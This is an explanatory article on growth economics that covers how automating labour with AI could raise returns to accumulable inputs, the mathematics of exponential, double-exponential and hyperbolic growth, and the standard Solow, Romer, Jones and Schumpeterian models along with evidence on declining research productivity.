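# Decoupling and super-exponential growth: how growth models produce exponential and faster-than-exponential paths

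## Decoupling and the inputs to production

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. It is exponential when the percentage growth rate is constant, and super-exponential when that rate keeps rising. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) writes that output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900 and shows no sign of speeding up.

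A common explanation for the constant growth rate is that production depends on people. Machines need workers to run them, research needs researchers, and extra investment does little to speed up population growth. If machines could do this work, output could grow without more people. One might then expect the growth rate to rise once, from 2 per cent to 5 or 20, and stay there.

Some economists think the growth rate might keep climbing because an economy spends part of its output on machines, which produce more output, part of which buys more machines. If twice the machines produce exactly twice the output, growth is fast but steady. But a bigger economy can also pay for more research, which improves technology. If twice the machines plus the better technology produce more than twice the output, each doubling of output takes less time than the last.

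### Two senses of decoupling

The word "decoupling" is most familiar from environmental policy. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, the glossary to the UN climate panel's 2022 report on cutting emissions, distinguishes relative environmental decoupling, where emissions or a similar indicator grow more slowly than the economy, from absolute decoupling, where the indicator falls while the economy grows. *Decoupling Natural Resource Use and Environmental Impacts from Economic Growth* (Fischer-Kowalski, Swilling and colleagues, 2011) states the goal as raising resource productivity, the output an economy gets from each tonne of material, faster than the economy grows.

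In the argument about accelerating growth, decoupling instead means breaking the link between the growth of output and an input that is fixed or grows slowly. The input is usually human labour, but it can also be land, energy or materials. For example, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) write in *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, that artificial general intelligence "can decouple economic growth from human labor".

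Environmental decoupling concerns how growth affects resource use, whereas economic decoupling concerns how a scarce input affects growth. Either can happen without the other, since an economy staffed by robots might burn more energy every year, and one that still depends on its workers might cut its emissions.

### The production function

Economists describe how inputs become output with a production function. The best-known version, the Cobb–Douglas function, is

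Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. A is technology, the know-how that determines how much a given set of machines and workers can make. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly output responds to capital. In competitive markets it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third in modern economies.

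If α = 1/3 and output starts at 100, doubling the machines alone raises output to 126, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Adding the same number of machines again raises it to 144, and a third batch raises it to 159. The gains shrink from 26 to 18 to 15 because the same workers have more machines to look after. Doubling output by adding only machines takes eight times as many of them.

Now double the workers along with the machines. Output doubles exactly, to 200. Double A as well and it reaches 400.

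Returns to scale measure how much output rises when a given set of inputs all grow by the same factor. The function above has diminishing returns to capital alone, constant returns to capital and labour together, and increasing returns to capital, labour and technology. Saying that an economy has "constant returns" therefore means little without naming the inputs. Much of the disagreement over explosive growth is about which inputs to include.

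### Why ideas give increasing returns

The case for constant returns to capital and labour rests on a thought experiment called the replication argument. The Stanford economist Charles Jones explains that a firm can double the output of a computer factory by building an identical factory across the street and filling it with identical workers and materials. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, adds that the firm does not have to invent the computer a second time, which is the detail that matters most for growth.

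*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990), the work at the centre of Paul Romer's 2018 Nobel prize, distinguishes rival goods from non-rival ones. Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of them interferes with another's. Machines and hours of a worker's time are both rival. A design is non-rival because any number of factories can follow it at once. The paper also applies this distinction within knowledge. The ability to add is rival because it belongs to one person, who can be in only one place. Training a second person costs as much as training the first, whereas copying a blueprint costs almost nothing.

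Romer's example is a maker of disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, and one factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer wrote "trillion" instead of "million", but the error doesn't affect the ratios.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles output to 4 million megabytes. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have had a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could build. Doubling the design hours, factories and workers therefore triples output, to 6 million megabytes a year.

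Research in this example has diminishing returns of its own, since twice the engineering time gives a drive only one and a half times as large. Output still triples, because the improvement applies to every drive in both factories. In symbols, with X for all the rival inputs and any multiple λ greater than 1,

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), and so F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

The first statement holds only if X includes every rival input, even the land under the factory and the metal in the drives. Romer was explicit that this is a claim about the production function, and that it holds even if nobody could actually copy every input. Growth, however, depends heavily on which inputs an economy can actually copy.

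### Accumulable inputs and fixed factors

An accumulable input is one that an economy can increase by investing output. The standard example is capital. Each year society saves a fraction s of output Y and turns it into new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing capital K wears out, so dK/dt = sY − δK. Higher output therefore leads to more capital. A fixed factor, such as land, is an input that investment cannot increase.

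For most of the last 10,000 years, on Davidson's account, a richer economy fed more people, who worked and had ideas, so labour accumulated along with capital and technology. The demographic transition, in which families had fewer children as they grew richer, broke that link in the late nineteenth century. The workforce kept growing, so labour did not become fixed in the way land is, but its growth no longer came from rising output.

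The change also weakened the loop that runs through technology. Output can pay for research, but as long as people do the research, the supply of people limits how much gets done. Labour therefore limits growth through both production and research.

How a modeller treats these inputs largely determines the answer. Davidson looked at studies that project world output to 2100 and found that all of them took labour from outside the model, often from UN population projections, and that most assumed steady technological progress. The only feedback loop left in such a model runs from output to capital and back, and diminishing returns make it too weak to sustain growth alone. These models cannot produce acceleration, so its absence from their projections is poor evidence against it.

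AI could make labour, or a substitute for it, accumulable again. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses "artificial labour" to mean an input that does tasks that would otherwise need human workers, but that firms can build, own and accumulate as they do machines.

### How easily one input replaces another

Whether a growing stock of machines can make up for a shortage of people depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how much producers shift between inputs when relative prices change. If machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to workers, producers raise the ratio of machines to workers by σ per cent.

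Left and right shoes are the extreme case of a low σ, with a value of zero. Someone with 100 of each has 100 pairs, and another thousand left shoes add no more pairs. For coal-fired and gas-fired power stations, σ is well above 1, because a country short of one can build more of the other and keep supplying electricity.

The table shows how much the effect of adding machines depends on whether σ is above or below 1. It uses a production function common in economics, in which σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs. With equal weights on machines (K) and workers (L), output is Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ). The number of workers stays at 1 while the number of machines increases. The middle column is the Cobb–Douglas function, where σ is exactly 1.

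| Machines | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, output cannot exceed 2, however many machines are added. When σ is 2, output eventually grows almost in proportion to the number of machines, and the fixed number of workers hardly limits it.

The evidence suggests that capital and labour are not close substitutes in today's economies. Trammell and Korinek's survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) takes σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, to be at most 1. It treats whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own as the central question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise says that, until now, accumulating machines has always left human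 labour as the bottleneck.

A single σ can mislead when applied to the whole economy, because machines may replace people completely in some tasks and hardly at all in others. What matters then is σ between tasks. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy compares the problem to an assembly line, where the slowest worker sets the pace however fast the others become. Jones and Tonetti build this into a growth model with σ between tasks well below 1. In their model, automation speeds up growth only very gradually, because the tasks still left to people limit total output.

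### Returns to what output can reproduce

Decoupling raises the weight in production of inputs that can be reproduced using output. How growth then proceeds depends on the returns to those inputs.

In a simple model, an economy makes everything with machines. Its output is K^c, where K is the stock of machines, and it invests a tenth of that output. If machines never wear out, the stock grows at a rate of 0.1 × K^(c−1) a year. If K starts at 1, growth starts at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of c. By the time the stock is a thousand times larger, growth has fallen to 5 per cent if c is 0.9, stayed at 10 per cent if c is 1, and doubled to 20 per cent if c is 1.1.

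In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add the exponent on capital to the long-run percentage gain in technology from 1 per cent more research. They put the second number at about 0.32, using earlier estimates for the United States. Growth accelerates if the sum is above 1 and output can be spent on research as freely as on machines.

Capital's exponent is now a third, which makes the sum about 0.65. Even that is too high, because research still depends on people. If machines could do all the work in both research and production, capital's exponent would rise to 1 and the sum to 1.32. If 5 per cent went to land and other natural resources, slightly more than Trammell and Korinek think they earn today, the sum would still be 1.27.

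*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, dismisses forecasts of this kind as a trivial result of "knife-edge" conditions, in which returns slightly below 1 give growth that fades and returns slightly above 1 send output to infinity. The outcome does depend on which side of 1 the returns fall, but the criticism has less force against these numbers because the margin is wide. On Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, capital's exponent could drop as low as 0.68 before the acceleration disappeared. Raising the exponent from a third to nearly 1 is the weaker step, because it requires machines to take over practically every task that matters.

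Even complete decoupling does not guarantee acceleration. In Restrepo's model, computers eventually do all the work that growth depends on, and output then grows at the same rate as the stock of computing power. Automating science as well does not produce runaway growth, because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so a richer economy does not build chips any faster. Thompson and colleagues question this assumption and ask for models that explain where the computing power comes from, although they expect the answer to involve slowing hardware progress and high costs. They also doubt that returns to labour and computing power alone would stay constant if rare earths, space or energy ran short.

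*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback effects. Higher output funds more research, and progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive only if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

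## Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

In the earlier example, an economy makes everything with machines and starts out growing at 10 per cent a year. Its stock of machines takes about 100 years to grow a thousandfold if the exponent on machines is 0.9, 69 years if it is 1, and 50 years if it is 1.1. The stock becomes infinite after another 50 years if the exponent is 1.1, but stays finite in the other two cases.

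One equation covers all three cases:

dx/dt = c x^(1+ε)

Here x is whatever is growing (output, machines, a population), c is a positive constant, and ε determines how the growth rate changes with x. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, g = c x^ε. If ε is 0, the growth rate is constant. If ε is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever x doubles, and if ε is −1, it halves.

### Solving the equation

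To find x at each date, put everything that involves x on one side, which gives x^(−1−ε) dx = c dt. Then add up both sides from date 0, when x is x0 and the growth rate is g0. If ε is 0, the result is the ordinary exponential, x = x0 e^(g0 t). For any other ε it is

x = x0 (1 − ε g0 t)^(−1/ε)

When ε is negative, the bracket grows with time, and x rises for ever but more slowly than any exponential. With ε = −1, x rises in a straight line. If it starts growing at 2 per cent a year, it doubles by year 50, when its growth rate has fallen to 1 per cent.

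When ε is positive, the bracket shrinks, and it reaches zero at the date

t* = 1/(ε g0)

As the bracket approaches zero, x goes to infinity. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, because with ε = 1 the curve is a hyperbola. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derive the same date for technology that improves itself. The date comes sooner if initial growth is faster or ε is larger. If growth starts at 2 per cent a year, x reaches infinity in 50 years when ε is 1 and in 500 years when ε is 0.1. If growth starts at 20 per cent, these times fall to 5 and 50 years.

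The first doubling takes (1 − 2^(−ε))/(ε g0) years, and each later doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. With ε = 1 and an initial growth rate g0 of 2 per cent a year, the doublings take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and infinitely many of them take 50 years in total. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the doubling-time formula to AI software.

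The date at which the model reaches infinity depends on what the starting doubling time measures. Li and colleagues take ε to be 0.39 and give AI software a doubling time of 4.5 months. If that figure describes the initial growth rate, the model reaches infinity after 16.7 months, and the first doubling takes only 3.9 months because growth speeds up along the way. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the model reaches infinity after 19 months.

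### Rising growth rates without an infinity

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without bound but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. People use the word "singularity" for both. Aghion and colleagues interpret Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction as Type II and say that Ray Kurzweil, who puts the singularity around 2045, seems to expect Type I.

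Depending on the value of ε in the equation above, growth slows, holds steady or runs to infinity, but no value gives a Type I explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) argues that recent models of AI progress fail to distinguish the two types because they all use an equation of this form.

The simplest Type I path is double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Aghion and colleagues get such a path when machines do all the work of production and technology improves at a steady rate. Suppose the growth rate starts at g0 and rises by a proportion k each year, so that g = g0 e^(kt). The growth rate is the speed at which the natural logarithm of x rises, so adding it up over time gives

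ln(x/x0) = (g0/k)(e^(kt) − 1)

The right-hand side is finite for every t, so x is finite too. For x to reach infinity by some date, its growth rate must rise without limit before that date. An exponential function stays bounded up to any finite date, but the growth rate on a hyperbolic path, 1/(ε(t* − t)), rises without limit as t approaches t*.

The two paths also differ in how much the growth rate rises each time x doubles. On a double-exponential path with g0 and k both equal to 2 per cent, each doubling adds about 1.4 percentage points, taking growth from 2 per cent to 3.4 and then 4.8. On a hyperbolic path with ε = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever x does, from 2 per cent to 4 and then 8.

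Ord gives a test for whether any equation of the form dx/dt = f(x) produces a singularity, where x reaches infinity in finite time. A small gain dx takes time dx/f(x), so the time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting value x0 to infinity. This integral is finite for f(x) = x^(1+ε) with any positive ε. It is infinite for x ln x, which produces double-exponential growth, and for x ln x ln(ln x), which produces triple-exponential growth.

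The range between exponential and hyperbolic growth is narrow, since x already reaches infinity in finite time when dx/dt = x (ln x)^1.01. Ord accepts that landing in this range might look like balancing on a knife's edge, but replies that it looks so unlikely mainly because modellers assume that dx/dt is a power of x.

Some accelerating growth is neither double-exponential nor hyperbolic. If the growth rate climbs from 2 per cent to 20 per cent and levels off there, growth is super-exponential only during the climb.

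### Three paths from the same start

In the tables below, all three paths start at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 2 per cent a year, compounded continuously. On the double-exponential path the growth rate rises by 2 per cent a year (not by 2 percentage points). The hyperbolic path has ε = 1.

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
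| 25 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.39 | 595 | – |

| Years taken by | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 34.7 | 26.3 | 25 |
| Second doubling | 34.7 | 17.2 | 12.5 |
| Third doubling | 34.7 | 12.8 | 6.25 |
| Fourth doubling | 34.7 | 10.2 | 3.1 |

Doubling times get shorter on both super-exponential paths, but on the double-exponential path they shrink more and more slowly. The twentieth doubling takes 2.4 years on the double-exponential path and 25 minutes on the hyperbolic path.

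After ten years the paths are hard to tell apart. The hyperbolic level is about 2 per cent above the exponential one, and a single deep recession can reduce output by more than that. The hyperbolic and double-exponential levels differ by only about 0.2 per cent, even though the hyperbolic path reaches infinity 40 years later and the double-exponential path always stays finite.

Plotting the data is of limited help in distinguishing the two paths. An exponential path is a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic. A hyperbolic path is a straight line when the logarithm of x is plotted against the logarithm of the time remaining until t*. But nobody can observe t*, so Smith and Moore's classroom exercise on world population has students try different dates until the line looks as straight as possible.

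Li and colleagues calculate how much data an ideal observer would need to tell whether improvements to AI software are arriving at a steady average rate or an increasing one. In their model, improvements arrive one at a time, at random. The observer sees every improvement and knows in advance both the starting rate and how quickly it would increase, which is much more information than economists can get from national accounts. If ε is 0.39 and each improvement makes the software 10 per cent better, the observer needs about 29 improvements to keep the chance of a wrong answer down to 5 per cent, by which time the software is sixteen times as capable as at the start. If each improvement makes the software only 1 per cent better, the observer needs about 130, by which time the software is less than four times as capable.

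Growth on a hyperbolic path can also be slow for a very long time. In the example with ε = 1, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left. It is 0.01 per cent when 10,000 years remain, and takes 9,000 years to reach 0.1 per cent. It then takes 900 years to reach 1 per cent and another 90 to reach 10 per cent. The world output figures that Davidson uses show a somewhat similar pattern. Growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. A long record of slow growth is therefore poor evidence either for or against a hyperbolic path.

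### What the infinity means

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two millennia. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The world's population on that day was a little over 8 billion.

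When ε is close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. In 1960 that point was 66 years away, and population was doubling roughly every 30 years. On the same curve, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's projections stayed fairly accurate until around 1993. Yet according to figures in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, so the growth rate had stopped rising about 25 years before the totals clearly strayed from the curve. Cohen thinks the equation failed because it left out the possibility that people would choose to have fewer children.

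Roodman ran into the same problem with economic output. A hyperbolic curve fits his estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE very well, but it reaches infinity in 2047. He added random shocks, hoping to make infinity possible rather than inevitable. The shocks made the timing vary widely. Of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not exploded by 5000 CE. But an eventual explosion remained practically certain, and the median date, starting from output in 2019, was still 2047, give or take 16 years.

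Economists have long been uneasy about results like this. Robert Solow, one of the founders of growth theory, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". Researchers usually conclude that the model stops applying before t*, because something it leaves out begins to matter, and none of them seems to expect infinite output. Roodman cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat a singularity in an equation as a sign of an approaching change of regime, like water coming to the boil.

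The equation ignores delay. It assumes that each gain starts producing further gains at once, but a factory takes time to build and an invention takes time to spread. On the hyperbolic path in the table, the economy would eventually have to double all its factories in 25 minutes, and then in half that time. Ord calls the time needed to go once round the feedback loop the *generation time*, and shows that output can reach infinity only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Li and colleagues prove a related result for their own model, in which any fixed delay, however short, turns a Type II explosion into a Type I, so that growth is double-exponential and output never reaches infinity. Physical limits could stop the acceleration altogether.

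A model that contains an infinity can still be useful. Economists find exponential models useful, although exponential growth cannot continue forever either. Ord points out that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of sizes. On the path in the table, output has grown a hundredfold six months before infinity. A model that broke down at that point would still have been right about the hundredfold increase, which is what matters to people living through it. But we cannot tell from the equation when the missing factors will take over. They might do so after a hundredfold increase, or before output has doubled.

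### Explosive growth as a threshold

Davidson uses "explosive growth" differently, to mean growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year. At that rate output doubles in less than three years. China, the best-known case of rapid growth in a large economy, averaged 9.5 per cent a year between 1979 and 2018.

The 30 per cent threshold is a level of the growth rate, whereas "hyperbolic" describes how the growth rate changes. An economy can pass the threshold and then grow at a constant rate. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can do all the work, technology improves at a steady rate, and 5 per cent of income goes to land. Its long-run growth rate is 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with about 1.5 times before automation. If growth had been 3 per cent before automation, it would rise to about 40 per cent and stay there, which is exponential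 growth with a very short doubling time. The double-exponential path in the table also crosses the threshold, in about year 128, but never becomes hyperbolic.

A hyperbolic path does not have to reach 30 per cent growth either. The one in the table reaches it only in about year 46, four years before the path becomes infinite. If the acceleration ended in year 45, growth would stay below the threshold. World population roughly followed a hyperbola for most of two thousand years, but its growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year.

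## Why standard growth models produce steady exponential growth

Economists have built most of their growth models to match the steady growth of the richest countries. To do this, each model needs an assumption that stops growth from fading or accelerating.

### Solow: technology from outside

The first modern growth models had trouble producing steady growth. In the 1930s and 1940s Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar assumed that output is proportional to capital. An economy that invests 10 per cent of its output, and whose capital is worth three years' output, then grows by 3.3 per cent a year. If its workforce grows by 1 per cent a year and each worker's productivity by 2 per cent, it has enough workers for only 3 per cent growth and eventually runs short of them. If it invests 8 per cent instead, it grows by 2.7 per cent and unemployment keeps rising. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*,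 points out that nothing in this theory makes the growth rate set by investment match the rate set by the workforce and its productivity.

Robert Solow's own model, from 1956, lets firms use more machines when workers become scarce and more workers when machines do. In its Cobb–Douglas form, the equations are the ones already introduced:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α) and dK/dt = sY − δK

Capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ. Because α is below 1, output rises more slowly than capital, so Y/K falls until investment only replaces worn-out capital. Suppose an economy with a fixed workforce and fixed technology invests 20 per cent of its output, and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. It stops growing when its capital is worth four years' output. If it then doubles its investment rate to 40 per cent, capital rises to eight years' output. With α = 1/3, output rises 41 per cent and then stops growing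 again.

Lasting growth therefore has to come from outside the model. If technology grows at a rate g_A and the workforce at n, capital and output end up growing at the same rate:

g_Y = g_A + αg_Y + (1−α)n

Output per person then grows at g_A/(1−α). Technology that improves by 1.3 per cent a year raises output per person by about 2 per cent a year, because a more productive economy also builds more machines.

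The growth rate is constant because the model takes g_A to be constant. Solow stresses that a rate set outside the model could just as well rise or fall, and that the model would not explain the change. He also points out that, contrary to a common belief, the model works without constant returns to scale, as long as the returns to capital diminish.

### AK and Romer: exactly constant returns

The AK model gets rid of diminishing returns by setting the exponent on capital to exactly 1:

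Y = AK, so growth = sA − δ

Here A is a fixed number, and K covers everything that investment can build up, including skills and sometimes knowledge. If A is 0.35 and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, an economy that invests 20 per cent of its output grows by 2 per cent a year, and one that invests 30 per cent grows by 5.5 per cent. Growth comes from investment, and the rate stays constant indefinitely because doubling the capital doubles the output.

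Solow saw models of this kind as a return to Domar with "sophisticated bells and whistles". He remarked of Domar's version that if countries could grow faster just by investing more, it would be hard to see why so few poor countries had chosen to do so.

Romer's 1990 model applies the same idea to technology. Economists now write the equation for new technology in a more general form, leaving out a constant:

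dA/dt = R^λ A^φ

R is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much faster technology improves when more people do research at the same time, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects further progress. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if new ideas get harder to find because people have already found the easiest ones.

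Romer set both exponents to 1, which makes the growth rate of technology (A) proportional to the number of researchers (R). A constant number of researchers then produces a constant percentage improvement every year. Romer acknowledged that "linearity in A is what makes unbounded growth possible" (quoted in Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*). He saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were running out.

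Solow thought that growth theorists often made such assumptions without justifying them. Suppose more research produces more innovations. If each innovation raises A by 1 per cent, a country that doubles its research doubles its growth rate. If each raises A by a fixed amount, the same number of innovations raises A by a smaller and smaller percentage as A grows. Solow did not know which assumption was closer to the truth, but warned that choosing the more powerful one amounts to assuming the more powerful conclusion. The essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) supports fixed amounts by citing the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that US productivity has risen in roughly equal steps for 130 years, with a single break around 1930.

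Romer's equation also conflicts with the historical record. In his model, if the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which is the double-exponential path described earlier. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that research had expanded enormously in the United States while growth had not sped up.

### Jones: growth from more researchers

Jones kept the general equation but let φ take any value below 1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

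g_A = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

More research raises the growth rate, while more advanced technology lowers it. The rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If research input grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g_A. Setting these equal gives

g_A = λn/(1−φ) = r n

where r = λ/(1−φ) is the returns to research, the long-run percentage gain in technology from 1 per cent more research input.

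The economy moves towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. If technology is improving faster than r n, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and progress slows. If technology is improving more slowly than r n, the numerator grows faster and progress speeds up.

Growth in this model comes from the growing number of researchers, and its rate is constant because the population growth rate, n, is constant. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because people inside the model make the discoveries, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. A government that funds more research gets better technology, but not permanently faster growth.

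With r = 0.32, research input that grows by 4 per cent a year improves technology by 1.3 per cent a year. Allowing for the extra machines, output per person grows by about 1.9 per cent a year, close to the actual figure. But research input can grow faster than population only while the share of people who are researchers rises. If growth in research input slows to 1 per cent a year, technology improves by 0.3 per cent a year and output per person grows by about 0.5 per cent. If research input stops growing, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

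### Aghion and Howitt: growth with a constant population

In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a model around creative destruction, the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for new products driving out old ones. In their model, innovation improves existing products and makes the old versions obsolete. *Product Variety* (Aghion and Howitt, 2008), a textbook chapter, contrasts this with Romer's model, in which innovation adds new products.

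A firm that invents a better version of a product has a monopoly until another firm improves on it. If each researcher makes μ innovations a year, and each innovation multiplies quality by q, then quality grows at the rate

g = μR ln q

One innovation every five years, each a 10 per cent improvement, gives growth of 1.9 per cent a year. The rate is constant because every innovation improves on the last by the same percentage (the same assumption as φ = 1) and because the number of researchers settles at a constant level. Competition also limits the pace of innovation. Trammell and Korinek explain that if innovations came faster and faster, each monopoly would end too soon to repay the cost of the research behind it.

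This model has the same difficulty as Romer's, because a larger population has more researchers and should grow faster. Several economists proposed a way out in the late 1990s, among them Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*. Young suggested that when innovation becomes more profitable, firms may respond by inventing more solutions to similar problems. If there are N product lines, the quality A_i of each line then follows

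dA_i/dt = c (R/N) A_i

where c is a constant. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, which makes ten to a product. If the population doubles, and the numbers of researchers and products double with it, there are still ten to a product and each product improves no faster than before. Growth continues even if the population is constant. A growing population adds a little more, because people value variety, but it does not make growth accelerate. All this requires φ to be exactly 1 within each product line, and the number of products to keep pace with the number of researchers.

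### Are ideas getting harder to find?

It is hard to tell from national statistics which model is right. If research expands twentyfold and the growth rate stays the same, ideas may have become harder to find, or the researchers may have spread out over twenty times as many products. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) therefore studies individual products, industries and firms as well as the whole US economy.

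They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the average income of men with a university degree. This gives less weight to less talented researchers, because they earn less. If φ is 1, research productivity should be constant. The table gives some of the figures from the 2017 working-paper version.

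| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |
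| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research at the end as at the start. The estimated fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted, and it is eightfold on the most conservative measure. For crops, the table includes only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues add research on pests and weeds, productivity falls less, and for cotton it rises. Research productivity also fell at more than 85 per cent of the sampled firms listed on the stock market.

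Life expectancy rises by a roughly constant number of years each decade, not by a constant percentage, so for medicine Bloom and colleagues count new drugs and years of life saved instead of growth rates. Productivity fell even on this easier test, with effort on the two diseases measured by the number of published clinical trials.

Poor records that missed early research could produce a false decline. For the chip industry, the study guards against this by including firms that few people now remember. Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the research the study counts for 1971.

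The economy-wide estimate of 1−φ in the published version is 3.1, assuming λ is 1, so research productivity falls by about 3.1 per cent whenever technology improves by 1 per cent. This makes φ about −2.1 and r about 0.32, the value Erdil and Besiroglu use. Each doubling of technology then takes 8.6 times as much research as the doubling before. In a passage that FAI quotes, Bloom and colleagues conclude that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

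The data constrain r more tightly than the two exponents that determine it, λ and φ. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, the same r implies that 1−φ is about 2.3. Trammell and Korinek point out that both λ and 1−φ could be very low or very high.

They also report a higher estimate of r, about 0.6, by the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu. As research expanded, it drew in people with less talent for it, so the true research input grew more slowly than the number of researchers, and each unit of input must have achieved more. Dividing by wages should correct for some of this, but the gap between 0.32 and 0.6 is a reason not to treat either figure as precise.

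### Objections to the evidence

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises productivity by a given percentage, rather than counting ideas directly. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper than "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"

Fort and colleagues count patents instead, matching them to US firms from 1977 to 2021. They find the same overall pattern, with research spending up threefold and productivity growth roughly flat. But patents per dollar of research rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1 per cent more on research obtained about 0.26 per cent more patents, and by the mid-2010s about 0.48 per cent more. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken. Growth was lower after 2002 for reasons common to firms in general, possibly including weaker benefits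 from other firms' ideas.

Patents cover only some ideas, and even a steady link within firms does not show that each patent adds as much growth to the whole economy as it used to. The growth models also depend less on how many patents a researcher produces than on how much growth results, and the ratio of growth to research remains low whatever the reason. But the study weakens the case for reading 3.1 as a measure of how hard discovery has become. If regulation or weaker competition increasingly held growth back, r could be higher than 0.32.

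Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, accept that progress on any one product gets harder, but deny that growth must therefore depend on population. In their example, improvements to film cameras eventually ran out, but digital cameras then made new improvements possible in sensors and software. In their model, new firms keep introducing products that allow further improvements in this way. When they fit the model to US data, a fall in population growth from 1 per cent to zero lowers growth in output per person only from 2 per cent to 1.78 per cent. In Jones's model, the same fall would cause growth to eventually fade away.

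That result depends on the model's assumption that a new product starts at a fixed fraction, about 87 per cent, of the average quality of existing products. Each new product therefore builds on most of the progress made so far, including progress on the products it replaces. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues acknowledge that growth would again depend on population if new products started at a fixed level of quality instead. They cite evidence that newer factories start out more productive than older ones did, which supports the idea that new products build on past progress, but not the exact proportion. They describe their calculation as an illustration, not a rigorous estimate.

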